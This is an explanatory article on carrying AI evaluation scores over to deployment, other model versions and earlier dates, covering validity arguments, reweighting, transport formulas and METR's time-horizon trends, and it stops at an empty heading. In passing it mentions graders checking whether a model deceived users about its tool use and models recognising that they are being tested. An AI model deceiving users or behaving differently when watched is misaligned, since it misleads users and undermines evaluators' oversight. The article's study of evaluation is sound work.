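# Extrapolating AI evaluation scores to deployment, to other model versions and to earlier conditions

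## What it means to carry a score from one condition to another

An evaluation of an AI system is a systematic assessment of what the system can do, how it behaves or what effects it may have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts assessments made before and after deployment as evaluations. Deployment is the point at which a developer puts a system into operational use. Many evaluations are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which testers compare systems. Each result measures one version of a model, in one setting, at one time.

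The people who rely on that result usually want to know about a different condition. A developer deciding on a release wants to know how often the model will misbehave among real users. A regulator may have only a predecessor's score, and a researcher reconstructing a timeline may need to know how capable a model was months before anyone tested it. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the fact that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. How far a score carries over depends on how the condition the evaluator measured differs from the one in question.

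### What a score is

To produce a score, an evaluator sends a model a set of prompts (questions, instructions or other inputs), records the outputs and applies a scoring rule to each. The score is usually the average. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write it as the empirical error:

R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the model, xᵢ is one of the n test inputs, yᵢ is its correct answer, and ℓ is the penalty for the gap between output and answer. If ℓ equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, R̂ is the share of test items on which the model failed. The expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], is the average penalty over the whole population from which the test items came. Evaluators observe R̂, but most uses of a score concern R or some quantity even less directly related to R̂.

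Some evaluations test what a system can do, and others test what it tends to do. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) calls these capabilities and propensities. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) formalise the difference in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. More of a capability never lowers the chance of success on a task, but a system can fail through either too much or too little of a propensity. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values of $10, $15 and $5 are easy to calculate, so a system that picks the first or the last option probably leans towards caution or recklessness.

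Capability scores and propensity scores carry over to new conditions differently. A success on a hard task is some evidence that the model can do similar tasks, provided that the answer was not in its training data. A failure rate for a behaviour depends heavily on how many tempting situations the designers put into the test, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues criticise existing propensity scores for this sensitivity. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) goes further and argues that a harm rate belongs jointly to the model, the procedure for provoking harm, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling method, rather than to the model alone. A stricter scoring rule, for example, gives a different rate for the same model.

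### Source condition, target condition and the four directions

The source condition is the model version, setting, task set and date at which an evaluator measured a score. The target condition is the one that someone uses the score to draw a conclusion about, and it can differ from the source condition in any of those four respects.

The most familiar step is to questions or requests that were not in the test. *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates benchmark accuracy (performance on the fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance across the wider universe of similar questions). Two models can differ significantly on the first measure and not on the second. Freiesleben and Zezulka list sufficient conditions for this step. The test data must be independent of the model (for instance, the developer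 did not train on them), the items must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. Production traffic, the conversations and tasks that real users give a released model, often breaks the requirement of a single distribution. Developers generally build safety tests from synthetic, handwritten or selected prompts that are meant to be difficult, severe or adversarial (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*), and most users do not send prompts like these.

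A score may also have to carry over to another setting. In a test, the model runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its prompts, tools and memory and scores its output. Users reach the model through different software, perhaps with a web browser attached or a long conversation already under way. Scoring can also depend on access to the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI gave their automated graders the full reasoning to judge whether a model had, for example, deceived a user about its use of tools. Outside evaluators usually cannot see that text, so they may be scoring the same conduct on less evidence.

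A score may also be carried from one version of a model to another. Developers save snapshots of a model, called checkpoints, during its training or release. Between two snapshots they may apply reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones, and this can change what the model does as well as what it can do. A score for the earlier snapshot then comes from a related model, not the one in use.

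Finally, the target condition may be at another date. An unaltered model can fail more or less often than before because its users change. Williams and colleagues mention new applications, world events, newly connected tools and seasonal patterns as reasons past traffic may not resemble future traffic. A score can also be carried to an earlier date by back-calculation, which means inferring an earlier value from a later measurement and an assumed rule of change. This is safe only within one phase, a stretch of the process during which that rule holds.

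A single conclusion often involves several of these steps. When a developer uses a pre-release test to forecast next quarter's failure rate, the cases, the setting and the date all change, and the version changes too if training continues after the test.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

Interpolation estimates a value between measured points, while extrapolation infers a value in a target condition outside the conditions measured. (Freiesleben and Zezulka use "extrapolation" more narrowly, for the step from one benchmark to others for the same kind of task.) To see why the distinction matters, suppose a model fails on 4% of prompts after 1,000 training steps and on 2% after 3,000. One analyst assumes that the rate falls in a straight line, another that it halves every 2,000 steps.

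| Training step | Straight line | Halving every 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (back-calculated) | 5% | 5.7% |
| 2,000 (interpolated) | 3% | 2.8% |
| 5,000 (extrapolated) | 0% | 1% |
| 7,000 (extrapolated) | −2% | 0.5% |

The two analysts' predictions differ little between the two measurements, but by step 5,000 one analyst predicts no failures and the other predicts one per hundred prompts. At step 7,000 the straight line gives an impossible negative failure rate. Both rules fit the measurements perfectly, so the measurements cannot show which is right. Interpolation requires assumptions too, since the rate could have jumped and recovered between steps 1,000 and 3,000. A target can also lie inside the measured range in one respect and outside it in another. For example, predicting the score of a snapshot from step 2,000 in an untested harness is extrapolation, even though step 2,000 lies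 between the measured steps.

### Three sources of error

Sampling error arises because an evaluator tests a limited number of items, and a different draw would have given a somewhat different score. Evaluators usually express this error as a confidence interval, a range computed from the sample. A 95% interval comes from a method whose ranges contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) noted that such intervals were still largely missing from question-and-answer tests of language models. The width of the interval depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. NIST finds wider intervals for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy, because an estimate that covers unseen questions must also account for chance in which questions entered the benchmark.

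Kaur examines Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 held-out prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Treating each prompt as one independent trial, she calculates an informative 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses. Users receive responses, so the rate per response is what matters to them. Nobody can calculate that rate from the published figures, and a narrower interval around 4 in 328 would not change this.

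Carrying a score from one condition to another adds error from the difference between them, and this error remains however many items the evaluator adds from the same source. Kaur argues that a model could pass every item in a test and still fail often in use, because its failures may all lie in a region of possible prompts that the test almost never samples and that users visit constantly. Unless some further assumption links the test prompts to the real ones, a clean result puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use. This argument doesn't establish how often real tests go wrong so badly. Errors from different sources can also offset one another, so a forecast can be close to the truth even when its conditions match the target poorly. In their forecasts for an OpenAI model, Williams and colleagues found that the error from an imperfect copy of the production environment and the error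 from using older conversations sometimes pointed in opposite directions and partly cancelled.

An evaluator who knows of a difference between two conditions can try to correct for it, but the correction requires a rule that links the source to the target, such as a straight line, a steady halving, or a fixed ratio between test and use. The two analysts in the table above disagree because they assume different rules, at least one of which is wrong. Testing more prompts at steps 1,000 and 3,000 would make the scores they both start from more precise but would not settle the disagreement. A measurement at step 5,000 would settle it, and more snapshots within the measured range might give evidence against one of the rules.

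### Reweighting a test score: a worked example

All three errors appear in a simple correction that evaluators can make to a behaviour score. In an invented example, a test contains 500 adversarial prompts, designed to provoke a failure, and 500 ordinary ones. The model fails on 25 of the adversarial prompts (5%) and 5 of the ordinary ones (1%). The evaluator reports 30 failures in 1,000, or 3%.

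Suppose that only 1% of the prompts in production traffic are adversarial. The expected rate in use is each type's failure rate multiplied by that type's share of traffic:

(0.01 × 5%) + (0.99 × 1%) = 0.05% + 0.99% = 1.04%

The reported score was too high by a factor of almost three, although all 1,000 results were correct. A confidence interval would not have revealed this, because it accounts only for sampling error. An exact 95% interval for 30 failures out of 1,000 is about 2.0% to 4.3%, which does not include 1.04%.

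The corrected figure has more sampling error than its two decimal places suggest. Nearly all of the expected failures now come from ordinary prompts, and the failure rate for those is based on five failures in 500. The exact confidence interval for that rate is roughly 0.3% to 2.3%. With the adversarial failure rate held at 5%, the estimated failure rate in use ranges from about 0.4% to 2.3%. The evaluator devoted half of the test to adversarial prompts, which contribute only 0.05 percentage points to the estimate. That may still have been sensible if adversarial failures are more harmful, since a failure rate doesn't account for severity.

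The correction also assumes a rule, namely that the failure rate within each type is the same in use as in the test. It changes the mix and nothing else. If the rates within the types shift, the answer shifts with them:

| Assumption about real use | Adversarial rate | Ordinary rate | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rates as in the test | 5% | 1% | 1.04% |
| Adversarial rate doubles | 10% | 1% | 1.09% |
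| Ordinary rate doubles | 5% | 2% | 2.03% |
| Ordinary rate falls to a fifth | 5% | 0.2% | 0.25% |

The rate on ordinary prompts might shift because those in the test may be single short questions, while real users hold long conversations, attach files and ask the model to operate tools. An evaluator can divide "ordinary" into finer types and weight each one separately, which makes a constant rate within each type more believable. But every division leaves fewer test items per type, so the sampling error grows.

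Two published proposals use the same arithmetic. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 safety benchmarks by Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), suggests multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by the frequency of such requests in real conversations. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends reweighting the tasks or subjects of well-known ability benchmarks by their share of actual use, so the problem affects tests of ability as well as tests of behaviour. Both proposals require the rate within each type to be the same in the benchmark as in actual use. For Yu and colleagues' method, the benchmark requests in a category must be about as hard to refuse as the ones users really make, which is doubtful when designers picked the benchmark prompts for their difficulty.

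The assumption is much safer if the evaluator draws the test prompts from production traffic. For future work on rare failures, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for it. The evaluator then knows how much each type was oversampled, and the prompts within each type are real. The test setting may still differ from deployment, and next month's conversations may differ from the ones sampled.

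### Three views of the step

Researchers disagree about what justifies going from the source condition to the target. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that every step beyond the test needs its own evidence, set out in a validity argument that states how assumptions and evidence lead from a score to a conclusion. Others think trends fitted to many past scores can be used to predict later ones. For example, forecasters project a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. Williams and colleagues favour deployment simulation, in which a developer replays the opening of past real conversations to an unreleased model, measures its replies, and checks the forecast against production traffic after release.

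## The view that each step beyond the test needs its own evidence

Educational testers faced the problem of extrapolating from test scores long before AI evaluators did. A university that admits students based on an exam assumes that they would have done about as well on other questions, and that doing well on such questions is related to doing well in the course. Validity theory is the study of what justifies such assumptions. Several researchers now apply it to AI, and they hold that each step from a score to a conclusion needs its own evidence.

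### Kane's argument-based account

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, holds that testers have to validate a particular interpretation or use of a test's scores, not the test itself. They first write out the inferences that lead from the responses to the conclusion, with the assumptions behind each. Then they check whether the argument is coherent and complete and whether its assumptions are plausible.

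Suppose a hospital wants a model to summarise patients' notes, and the model scored 95% on a test of such summaries. On Kane's account, the hospital needs four inferences to get from the model's outputs to a decision about using it. The scoring inference assumes that the graders' marks fairly record how good each summary was. Generalization goes from performance on the test notes to performance on other notes of the same kind. Extrapolation goes from performance on the test to performance on the wards, where notes may be half-finished and staff in a hurry. The decision inference goes from expected performance on the wards to using the model there.

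Each inference needs a different kind of evidence. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on simulation-based testing, lists rater training as evidence for scoring, sampling strategy and sample size for generalization, and the authenticity of the setting for extrapolation. Adding ten thousand more notes to the hospital's test would strengthen the generalization but not the extrapolation. Kane also says that more ambitious claims need more evidence, so the hospital needs much less evidence to predict next week's test score than to predict what will happen to patients.

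### Conditions for an inference from a benchmark

Freiesleben and Zezulka, whose paper *Philosophy of Science* accepted in August 2026, adapt this account to machine learning. They summarise it in a schema:

M(F) ∧ A → I

M(F) stands for the measurements on a set of models F, A for the additional assumptions and I for the inference. The measurements and the assumptions together imply the inference. Someone who doubts the conclusion but accepts the measurements must therefore doubt something in A, and the evaluator's job is to write A down so that others can find the weak point. The two philosophers give sufficient conditions for several common inferences:

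| Inference | What the evaluator concludes | Sufficient conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The expected score on data of the same kind | Test data independent of the model; items drawn independently from one distribution; enough items |
| Extrapolation | The score on other benchmarks for the task | Similar performance across related problems and data; scores on one metric informative about scores on others |
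| Conceptualization | Performance on the task itself | Benchmark captures the essentials of the task; data represent its classes; metric reflects success |
| Decision | What to do, given the performance | Decision rule reflects costs and benefits; is fair across subgroups; has no harmful systemic effects |

Kane uses "extrapolation" for what others divide into extrapolation and conceptualization. Weaker conditions are sometimes enough for generalization. If developers have adjusted their models to earlier results on the same test, for example, the generalization may still hold, but the error bounds widen and the evaluator needs more items.

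In this procedure, the evaluator states the intended inference, specifies the conditions under which it would hold, gathers evidence for and against each condition, and then narrows the inference to what the evidence supports. The evaluator usually has to repeat these steps.

Freiesleben and Zezulka apply this view to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that dominated computer vision research in the 2010s. Reported error rates in its annual contest fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and researchers took this as progress on image classification in general. To test that generalization, Recht and colleagues built a new test set in 2019, following the original recipe for collecting photographs. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on it, although their ranking stayed the same. The drop was smaller for the newer and more accurate models, which would not be expected if years of tuning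 to the old test had caused it. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the two teams had collected the photographs. Because scores fell even though they had tried to reproduce the original conditions, the result is a reason for caution about extending a score to conditions that differ more.

The pattern was similar on other image collections, where absolute scores dropped sharply but rankings mostly held. In one study of 16 models, the ImageNet ranking almost perfectly matched the rankings on other classification tasks. The labels were also a problem, because about 20% of the photographs have several plausible labels but only one official label each. The contest counted a prediction as correct if the official label was among the model's five guesses, so a model could get full credit for a picture of a miniature schnauzer while also guessing "tiger" and "shovel".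 Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better, but gives much weaker support to claims about absolute error rates elsewhere.

Relying on rankings alone helps a developer choose between two models, but it doesn't help one who must keep a failure below a fixed rate. Rankings can also differ between a test and the behaviour it is meant to predict. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, cites a study by Jung and colleagues, who gave language models questionnaires that psychologists use on people. The models' ranking on the questionnaires did not match their ranking by behaviour on related tasks, and for sexism and racism the two rankings ran in opposite directions. Stable rankings among image classifiers are therefore poor evidence that tests of a propensity will rank models correctly.

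Conclusions drawn from low scores also need their own evidence. In the 2017 Fragile Families Challenge, 160 submitted models predicted outcomes such as school grades and material hardship for American 15-year-olds. The best score was 0.23, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Freiesleben and Zezulka accept that predictions from the data usually available will probably be poor. They reject the stronger conclusion that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable, because more families or better-chosen questions might have changed the result. An evaluator who infers from a failed test that a model lacks a dangerous ability faces the same problem, because the model might have shown the ability with better prompts or tools.

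### Rival descriptions of the same success

Reynolds's paper is a single-author preprint, so it carries less authority than the work it builds on, but it addresses a problem that the table of conditions leaves unresolved. People usually make several inferences in a row from a score, often with evidence from different studies, and someone has to check that the studies fit together.

This view draws on a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Suppose every emerald examined before some time t was green. This fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are green, but it fits equally well the hypothesis that all emeralds are "grue", where a thing is grue if it was first examined before t and is green, or if it was not examined before t and is blue. The two hypotheses predict different colors for the next emerald, examined after t. The analysts who drew a straight line and a steady halving through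 the same two failure rates were in the same position.

Ordinary descriptions of benchmark results can be rivals in the same way as "green" and "grue". A model that passes a legal test may be good at legal reasoning, at answering legal questions when someone supplies the text, or at recognising questions drawn from familiar sources. All three descriptions fit the score, but they imply different predictions about how the model would perform if a lawyer asked it to find the current law and write a memo about it. More questions of the same type would not distinguish between them. Reynolds calls an extension from observed to unobserved cases projectible if there is warrant for it, and looks for that warrant in samples from the target, deliberate variation of suspect features, background knowledge, and repetition with new systems, sites or periods.

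### Why two sound steps may not make a sound chain

Reynolds states the problem of joining inferences as a principle of non-composition:

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Even if there is enough evidence for each of two inferences separately, there may not be enough, for the same purpose, to make one and then the other.

To check a join, an evaluator compares the end of one inference with the start of the next in five fields:

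- the object (a base model, an application built on it, or a memo that a lawyer has corrected);
- the population of cases, given as a rule for which cases count;
- the conditions, such as prompts, databases and instructions to reviewers;
- the outcome that someone recorded;
- the period, including the version of the system.

Any mismatch between the test and the situation a score is applied to needs its own evidence. A shared label like "legal tasks" doesn't provide that evidence, and neither does a product name that stays the same when the developer changes the model.

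Vendors of legal-research software advertised their tools as free of hallucination, meaning invented or unsupported statements, because the tools retrieved material from trusted legal databases. They inferred the quality of the finished answers from a property of one component, without measuring the answers. Magesh and colleagues (2025), whose findings Reynolds reports, found no empirical evidence for this claim. When they tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, both hallucinated on more than 17% of queries, and the Thomson Reuters product gave incomplete answers on more than 60%. These figures describe the products as they were when tested.

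The link between two steps can fail even when both have been measured. Reynolds invents a case in which a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the text, and lawyers catch 99% of fabricated citations in drafts from an application that searches for its own sources. Both findings are true, but multiplying the two percentages would produce a meaningless number. The application also misses a controlling case on 20% of requests, and the lawyers' instructions don't tell them to look for missing cases. As a result, a fifth of the final memos are defective, and neither study could have revealed this.

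Harder to spot is a failure that remains when all five fields match. Suppose that two systems each draft memos for the same 100 requests, and that reviewers catch 36 of the 40 defective drafts, or 90%. It seems reasonable to apply that 90% to each system:

| Invented figures, per 100 requests | Higher-scoring system | Lower-scoring system |
|---|---|---|
| Defective drafts | 10 | 30 |
| Defective drafts caught in review | 6 | 30 |
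| Defective memos predicted from the 90% average | 1 | 3 |
| Defective memos in fact | 4 | 0 |

The prediction gets the order of the systems wrong. The lower-scoring system invents citations, which any reviewer can check, while the higher-scoring one mostly leaves out cases that nothing in the draft points to. In probability terms, let B be the benchmark score, D the quality of the draft and Z the quality of the final memo. The forecast needs

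P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D, B) · P(D | B)

where the sum runs over the possible values of D. The review study supplies only P(Z | D), the chance of each final result given the draft. Evaluators can safely substitute this for P(Z | D, B) if the benchmark score adds no information about the outcome of review once they know the quality of the draft. Here it adds a great deal. Comparing the descriptions of the two studies would not have exposed the error, and finding it takes some knowledge of how the systems fail and how reviewers work.

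### What an average can hide

Evaluators can repair a join like this only if the original report kept the details, and many reports contain little more than averages. Suppose that someone scores N test items under two conditions, and that δᵢ is the change in the score of item i. Two summaries of the change are

L = (1/N) · Σ δᵢ  and  INS = (1/N) · Σ |δᵢ|

L is the net change, and INS (instability) is the average size of the changes regardless of direction. Reynolds constructs three sets of 100 items, each with L = 0. In the first, no item changes. In the second, 50 items improve by 0.20 and 50 get worse by 0.20, so INS is 0.20. In the third, no item changes, but ten items have an expected loss of 0.80 under both conditions. Because INS measures only changes, it is 0 for both the harmless first set and the third, where serious failures persist.

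A simulation with known true values shows the same problem with persistent failures. Reynolds estimated that the worst-affected tenth of items had deteriorated by 0.0013, where the true value was zero, and that the loss on the riskiest tenth was 0.7911, where the true value was 0.80. Both estimates were accurate, but a reader who saw only the deterioration figure would have thought the system safe. Reynolds built the scenario to have this property, so it doesn't show how often real systems have it.

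There is some evidence of offsetting changes. Zhang and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant text to benchmark questions and compared scores before and after. Across 32 pairings of a model with a benchmark, the median size of the net change was 0.0068 and the median instability was 0.0678, about ten times as large. The pairings share questions and related models, so the 32 results are not independent.

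### A formula for carrying over a causal effect

For one kind of claim, theorists have worked out exactly what evidence would be enough. Khosrowi, in *What's successful extrapolation*, distinguishes extending a trend beyond the data from carrying a claim that holds in one domain to another. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim studied the latter problem for causal effects in *External Validity* (2014). In a simple case, their transport formula is

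P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) · P\*(z)

P refers to probabilities in the source population and P\* to those in the target. The intervention is x, such as giving a model a search tool, and do(x) means that the experimenter sets x instead of observing it. The outcome is y, such as a wrong answer. The characteristic z, such as the type of request, differs in frequency between the two populations and may alter the effect of x on y. The sum runs over all values of z. This is the same reweighting used earlier for adversarial and ordinary prompts, applied to experimental results.

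Say that half the requests in an experiment are routine and half are novel. The search tool reduces errors on routine requests from 14% to 4% but increases them on novel ones from 16% to 20%. Overall, errors fall from 15% to 12%. If 90% of requests in real use are novel, the formula gives

- without the tool: (0.1 × 14%) + (0.9 × 16%) = 15.8%
- with the tool: (0.1 × 4%) + (0.9 × 20%) = 18.4%

The tool helped in the experiment but does harm in use. Nobody could have worked this out if the evaluator had published only the overall figures.

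Like that earlier correction, the formula fails if the rates within a type of request differ between source and target, for instance because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. It also fails if the target contains types of request that never occurred in the experiment, because there is no result to weight. The intervention can also change z itself. Users who learn that a model can search may start sending different requests, and the shares from before the change are then the wrong weights. Pearl and Bareinboim have other formulas for more complicated cases, but sometimes no formula can recover the target effect from the available data. These results concern causal effects, whereas Reynolds's audit also covers descriptions, predictions and interpretations, for which it offers no comparable guarantee.

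### Whether projectibility adds anything to Kane

A defender of Kane could say that he already requires a complete argument with every assumption supported, including those that connect one step to the next. Reynolds largely agrees and does not claim to have found a gap in Kane's theory. The reply is that Kane's maxim that a chain is as strong as its weakest link assumes there is a chain. When a developer publishes a benchmark score, a customer studies its own staff and a third party combines the findings, each study can be sound, but there may be no argument connecting them.

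This reply is fair, but it makes the contribution a practical one, so its value depends on whether filling in the five fields helps evaluators catch errors they would otherwise miss. Nobody has tested this, though Reynolds calls for such a study and concedes that an evaluator could fill in every field using poor evidence. The audit also depends on someone thinking of the right differences to check, which no form can ensure.

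### Whether any release decision could meet the standard

A more damaging objection is that the standard is impossible to meet. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, argues that econometricians' methods for carrying effects to new populations run into the "extrapolator's circle", meaning that they require so much knowledge of the target that someone who had it would hardly need to extrapolate. Developers face a version of this problem before deployment, because to show that a test predicts a model's behaviour in use, they need to know about behaviour they cannot yet observe.

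The philosopher Julian Reiss avoids the circle by denying that researchers must establish a claim in a model system before they can support it for the target. Reynolds similarly allows direct evidence from the target to replace the inference from the benchmark, and illustrates this with an imaginary law firm in Ontario. The firm tests an application on 200 past requests about termination clauses and 200 about reasonable notice, and lawyers review every draft. The firm accepts a defect rate of up to 3% in the final memos, but no citations that can't be traced to a source.

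For termination clauses, one of the 200 memos is defective. The upper 95% confidence bound is 2.35%, so the evidence supports that use. When the firm adds irrelevant cases to the search results, two memos are defective and the upper bound rises to 3.11%, which leaves the question unresolved. For reasonable notice, 18 memos are defective and the lower bound is 5.90%, so the firm must reject that use. These results don't show whether the developer's benchmark score predicted anything, but the firm doesn't need to know that to make these judgments.

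The study is expensive because two lawyers separately list the controlling authorities for each of the 400 requests before seeing any output, and other people score the memos blind. Reynolds answers that a firm can run a smaller study if it makes a weaker claim, for instance by auditing a few closed files and running the application alongside ordinary work for a while. After an update, only the links that the update affects need to be re-examined. Freiesleben and Zezulka's conditions are also sufficient conditions, so an inference that doesn't meet all of them can still have some value.

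These replies work better for the law firm than for a company about to release a model to the public. The firm has a record of its own requests and can hold back every memo until a lawyer has checked it. The company may have old conversations, but they were with a different model, and nobody will review most of the new one's answers. It could release the model to a few users first, but they may not resemble the rest. Reynolds adds that letting a high-stakes system cause harm in order to learn whether it is safe only shifts the consequences of uncertainty onto other people. The company may finish a careful audit with its most important links unresolved and still have to choose between releasing and waiting, which has drawbacks too. Knowing whether the failure rate in use is likely to be 1.2 or 50 times the rate in the test would help it choose, but an unresolved link provides no such estimate.

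## The view that fitted trends can carry scores forward

A company that can't establish every step in a validity argument may still have a long record of past scores. Some forecasters look for a quantity that has changed at a steady rate across many models, fit a curve to it, and use the curve to predict its value for a future model. They don't need to know why each model improved. Their evidence is that the same trend held as developers replaced one model with the next, and Reynolds counts such repetition across new systems as support for applying a description to unobserved cases.

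Most benchmarks are poorly suited to fitting trends. The best models reach the top score within a few years, after which the test can't measure further progress, and a test hard enough for current models would give every older one a zero. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed the time horizon as a metric that could cover both older and current models.

### Timing the tasks on people

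For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Identifying which of four files is a shell script, one of the shortest tasks, takes a person three seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. A program scores every task.

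To find these times, the researchers paid skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task (√(1 × 4) = 2). The professionals spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no human times. Each model then tried each task about eight times, inside a harness that gave it tools.

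### From success rates to a horizon

Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. Kwa and colleagues describe the decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is how long the task takes a human. The fit gives values of h and β for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

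The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate. Taking natural logarithms and solving for t gives

t = h · (p / (1 − p))^(−1/β)

For 80% success, p / (1 − p) is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). Two invented models with the same 50% horizon of 12 hours can then differ a great deal in the tasks they do reliably:

| Success rate | Horizon at slope 1 | Horizon at slope 0.6 |
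|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 99% | 7 minutes | 20 seconds |

Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1. OpenAI's GPT-5 falls in this range, with horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong.

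Nobody could use METR's tasks to measure the bottom row of the table. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the paper's main authors estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. Even the 80% figure comes from a single curve with two adjustable numbers, fitted to easy and hard tasks together, so it is not a separate measurement. If a model improves only on very long tasks, the curve can flatten and the model's 80% horizon can fall. METR (2026) tentatively suggested that its 80% horizons should be about 20% longer, but could not rule out any increase from zero to 50%.

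### What a horizon means

A model's two-hour horizon describes how much human work a task represents, not how long the model works alone. The model usually finishes much faster than a person would. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being even on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR keeps its current estimates.

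The human times also come from competent people who are new to the project. On fixes to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the models' success rates matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do what an experienced employee does in a day.

Horizons vary by orders of magnitude between kinds of work. The January note reports that they are similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight, and it puts one 2025 model's horizon for making coffee in the physical world at about two minutes. It also warns against equating a doubled horizon with doubled automation, since a model that needs half as many interventions may fail in ways that take longer to fix. Horizons of months or years are hard to interpret because people usually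 do such projects with colleagues and managers, while every METR task is self-contained. Nobody has specified how much help a model with a three-year horizon would get.

### The trend across models

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. A straight line on such a plot means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. Between GPT-2 in 2019 and OpenAI's o3 in 2025, the 50% horizon rose from 2 seconds to 110 minutes, doubling every 207 days on average (95% interval: 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, so the choice of success rate barely affected the doubling time.

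The best argument for extrapolating this line is that the rate of growth is much better known than any one model's horizon. In December 2025 METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. But most of the error is common to all the models. If the tasks are unusually easy for AI, every horizon comes out too long by a similar factor, which moves the whole line up without changing its slope.

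A constant error of this kind also has a limited effect on a forecast date. If every horizon is too long by a factor of k, the forecast is early by log₂(k) doublings. A tenfold error makes it early by 3.3 doublings, or just under two years at 207 days per doubling. So Kwa and colleagues could forecast that models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031 without knowing any current horizon precisely.

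*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, supports the first part of this argument. It allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The reanalysis could not cover an error that grows with task length, which could arise if, for instance, METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. Such an error would bend the trend line instead of shifting it, and human times are scarcest for long tasks.

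The pace depends much more on which years the forecaster includes. In January 2026, METR published Time Horizon 1.1, a new set of estimates based on 228 tasks. The last two columns below are calculated from its doubling times. The dates start from METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks | One-month horizon reached |
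|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold | February 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold | June 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17-fold | January 2027 |

(METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the first row combines old and new estimates.)

All three rows fairly summarize overlapping data, but after one year the fastest trend gives a horizon almost five times as long as the slowest does. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, which made the trend since 2023 steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, so some of the apparent acceleration could come from wrong estimates of how long the others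 take. A correction in March 2026 cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

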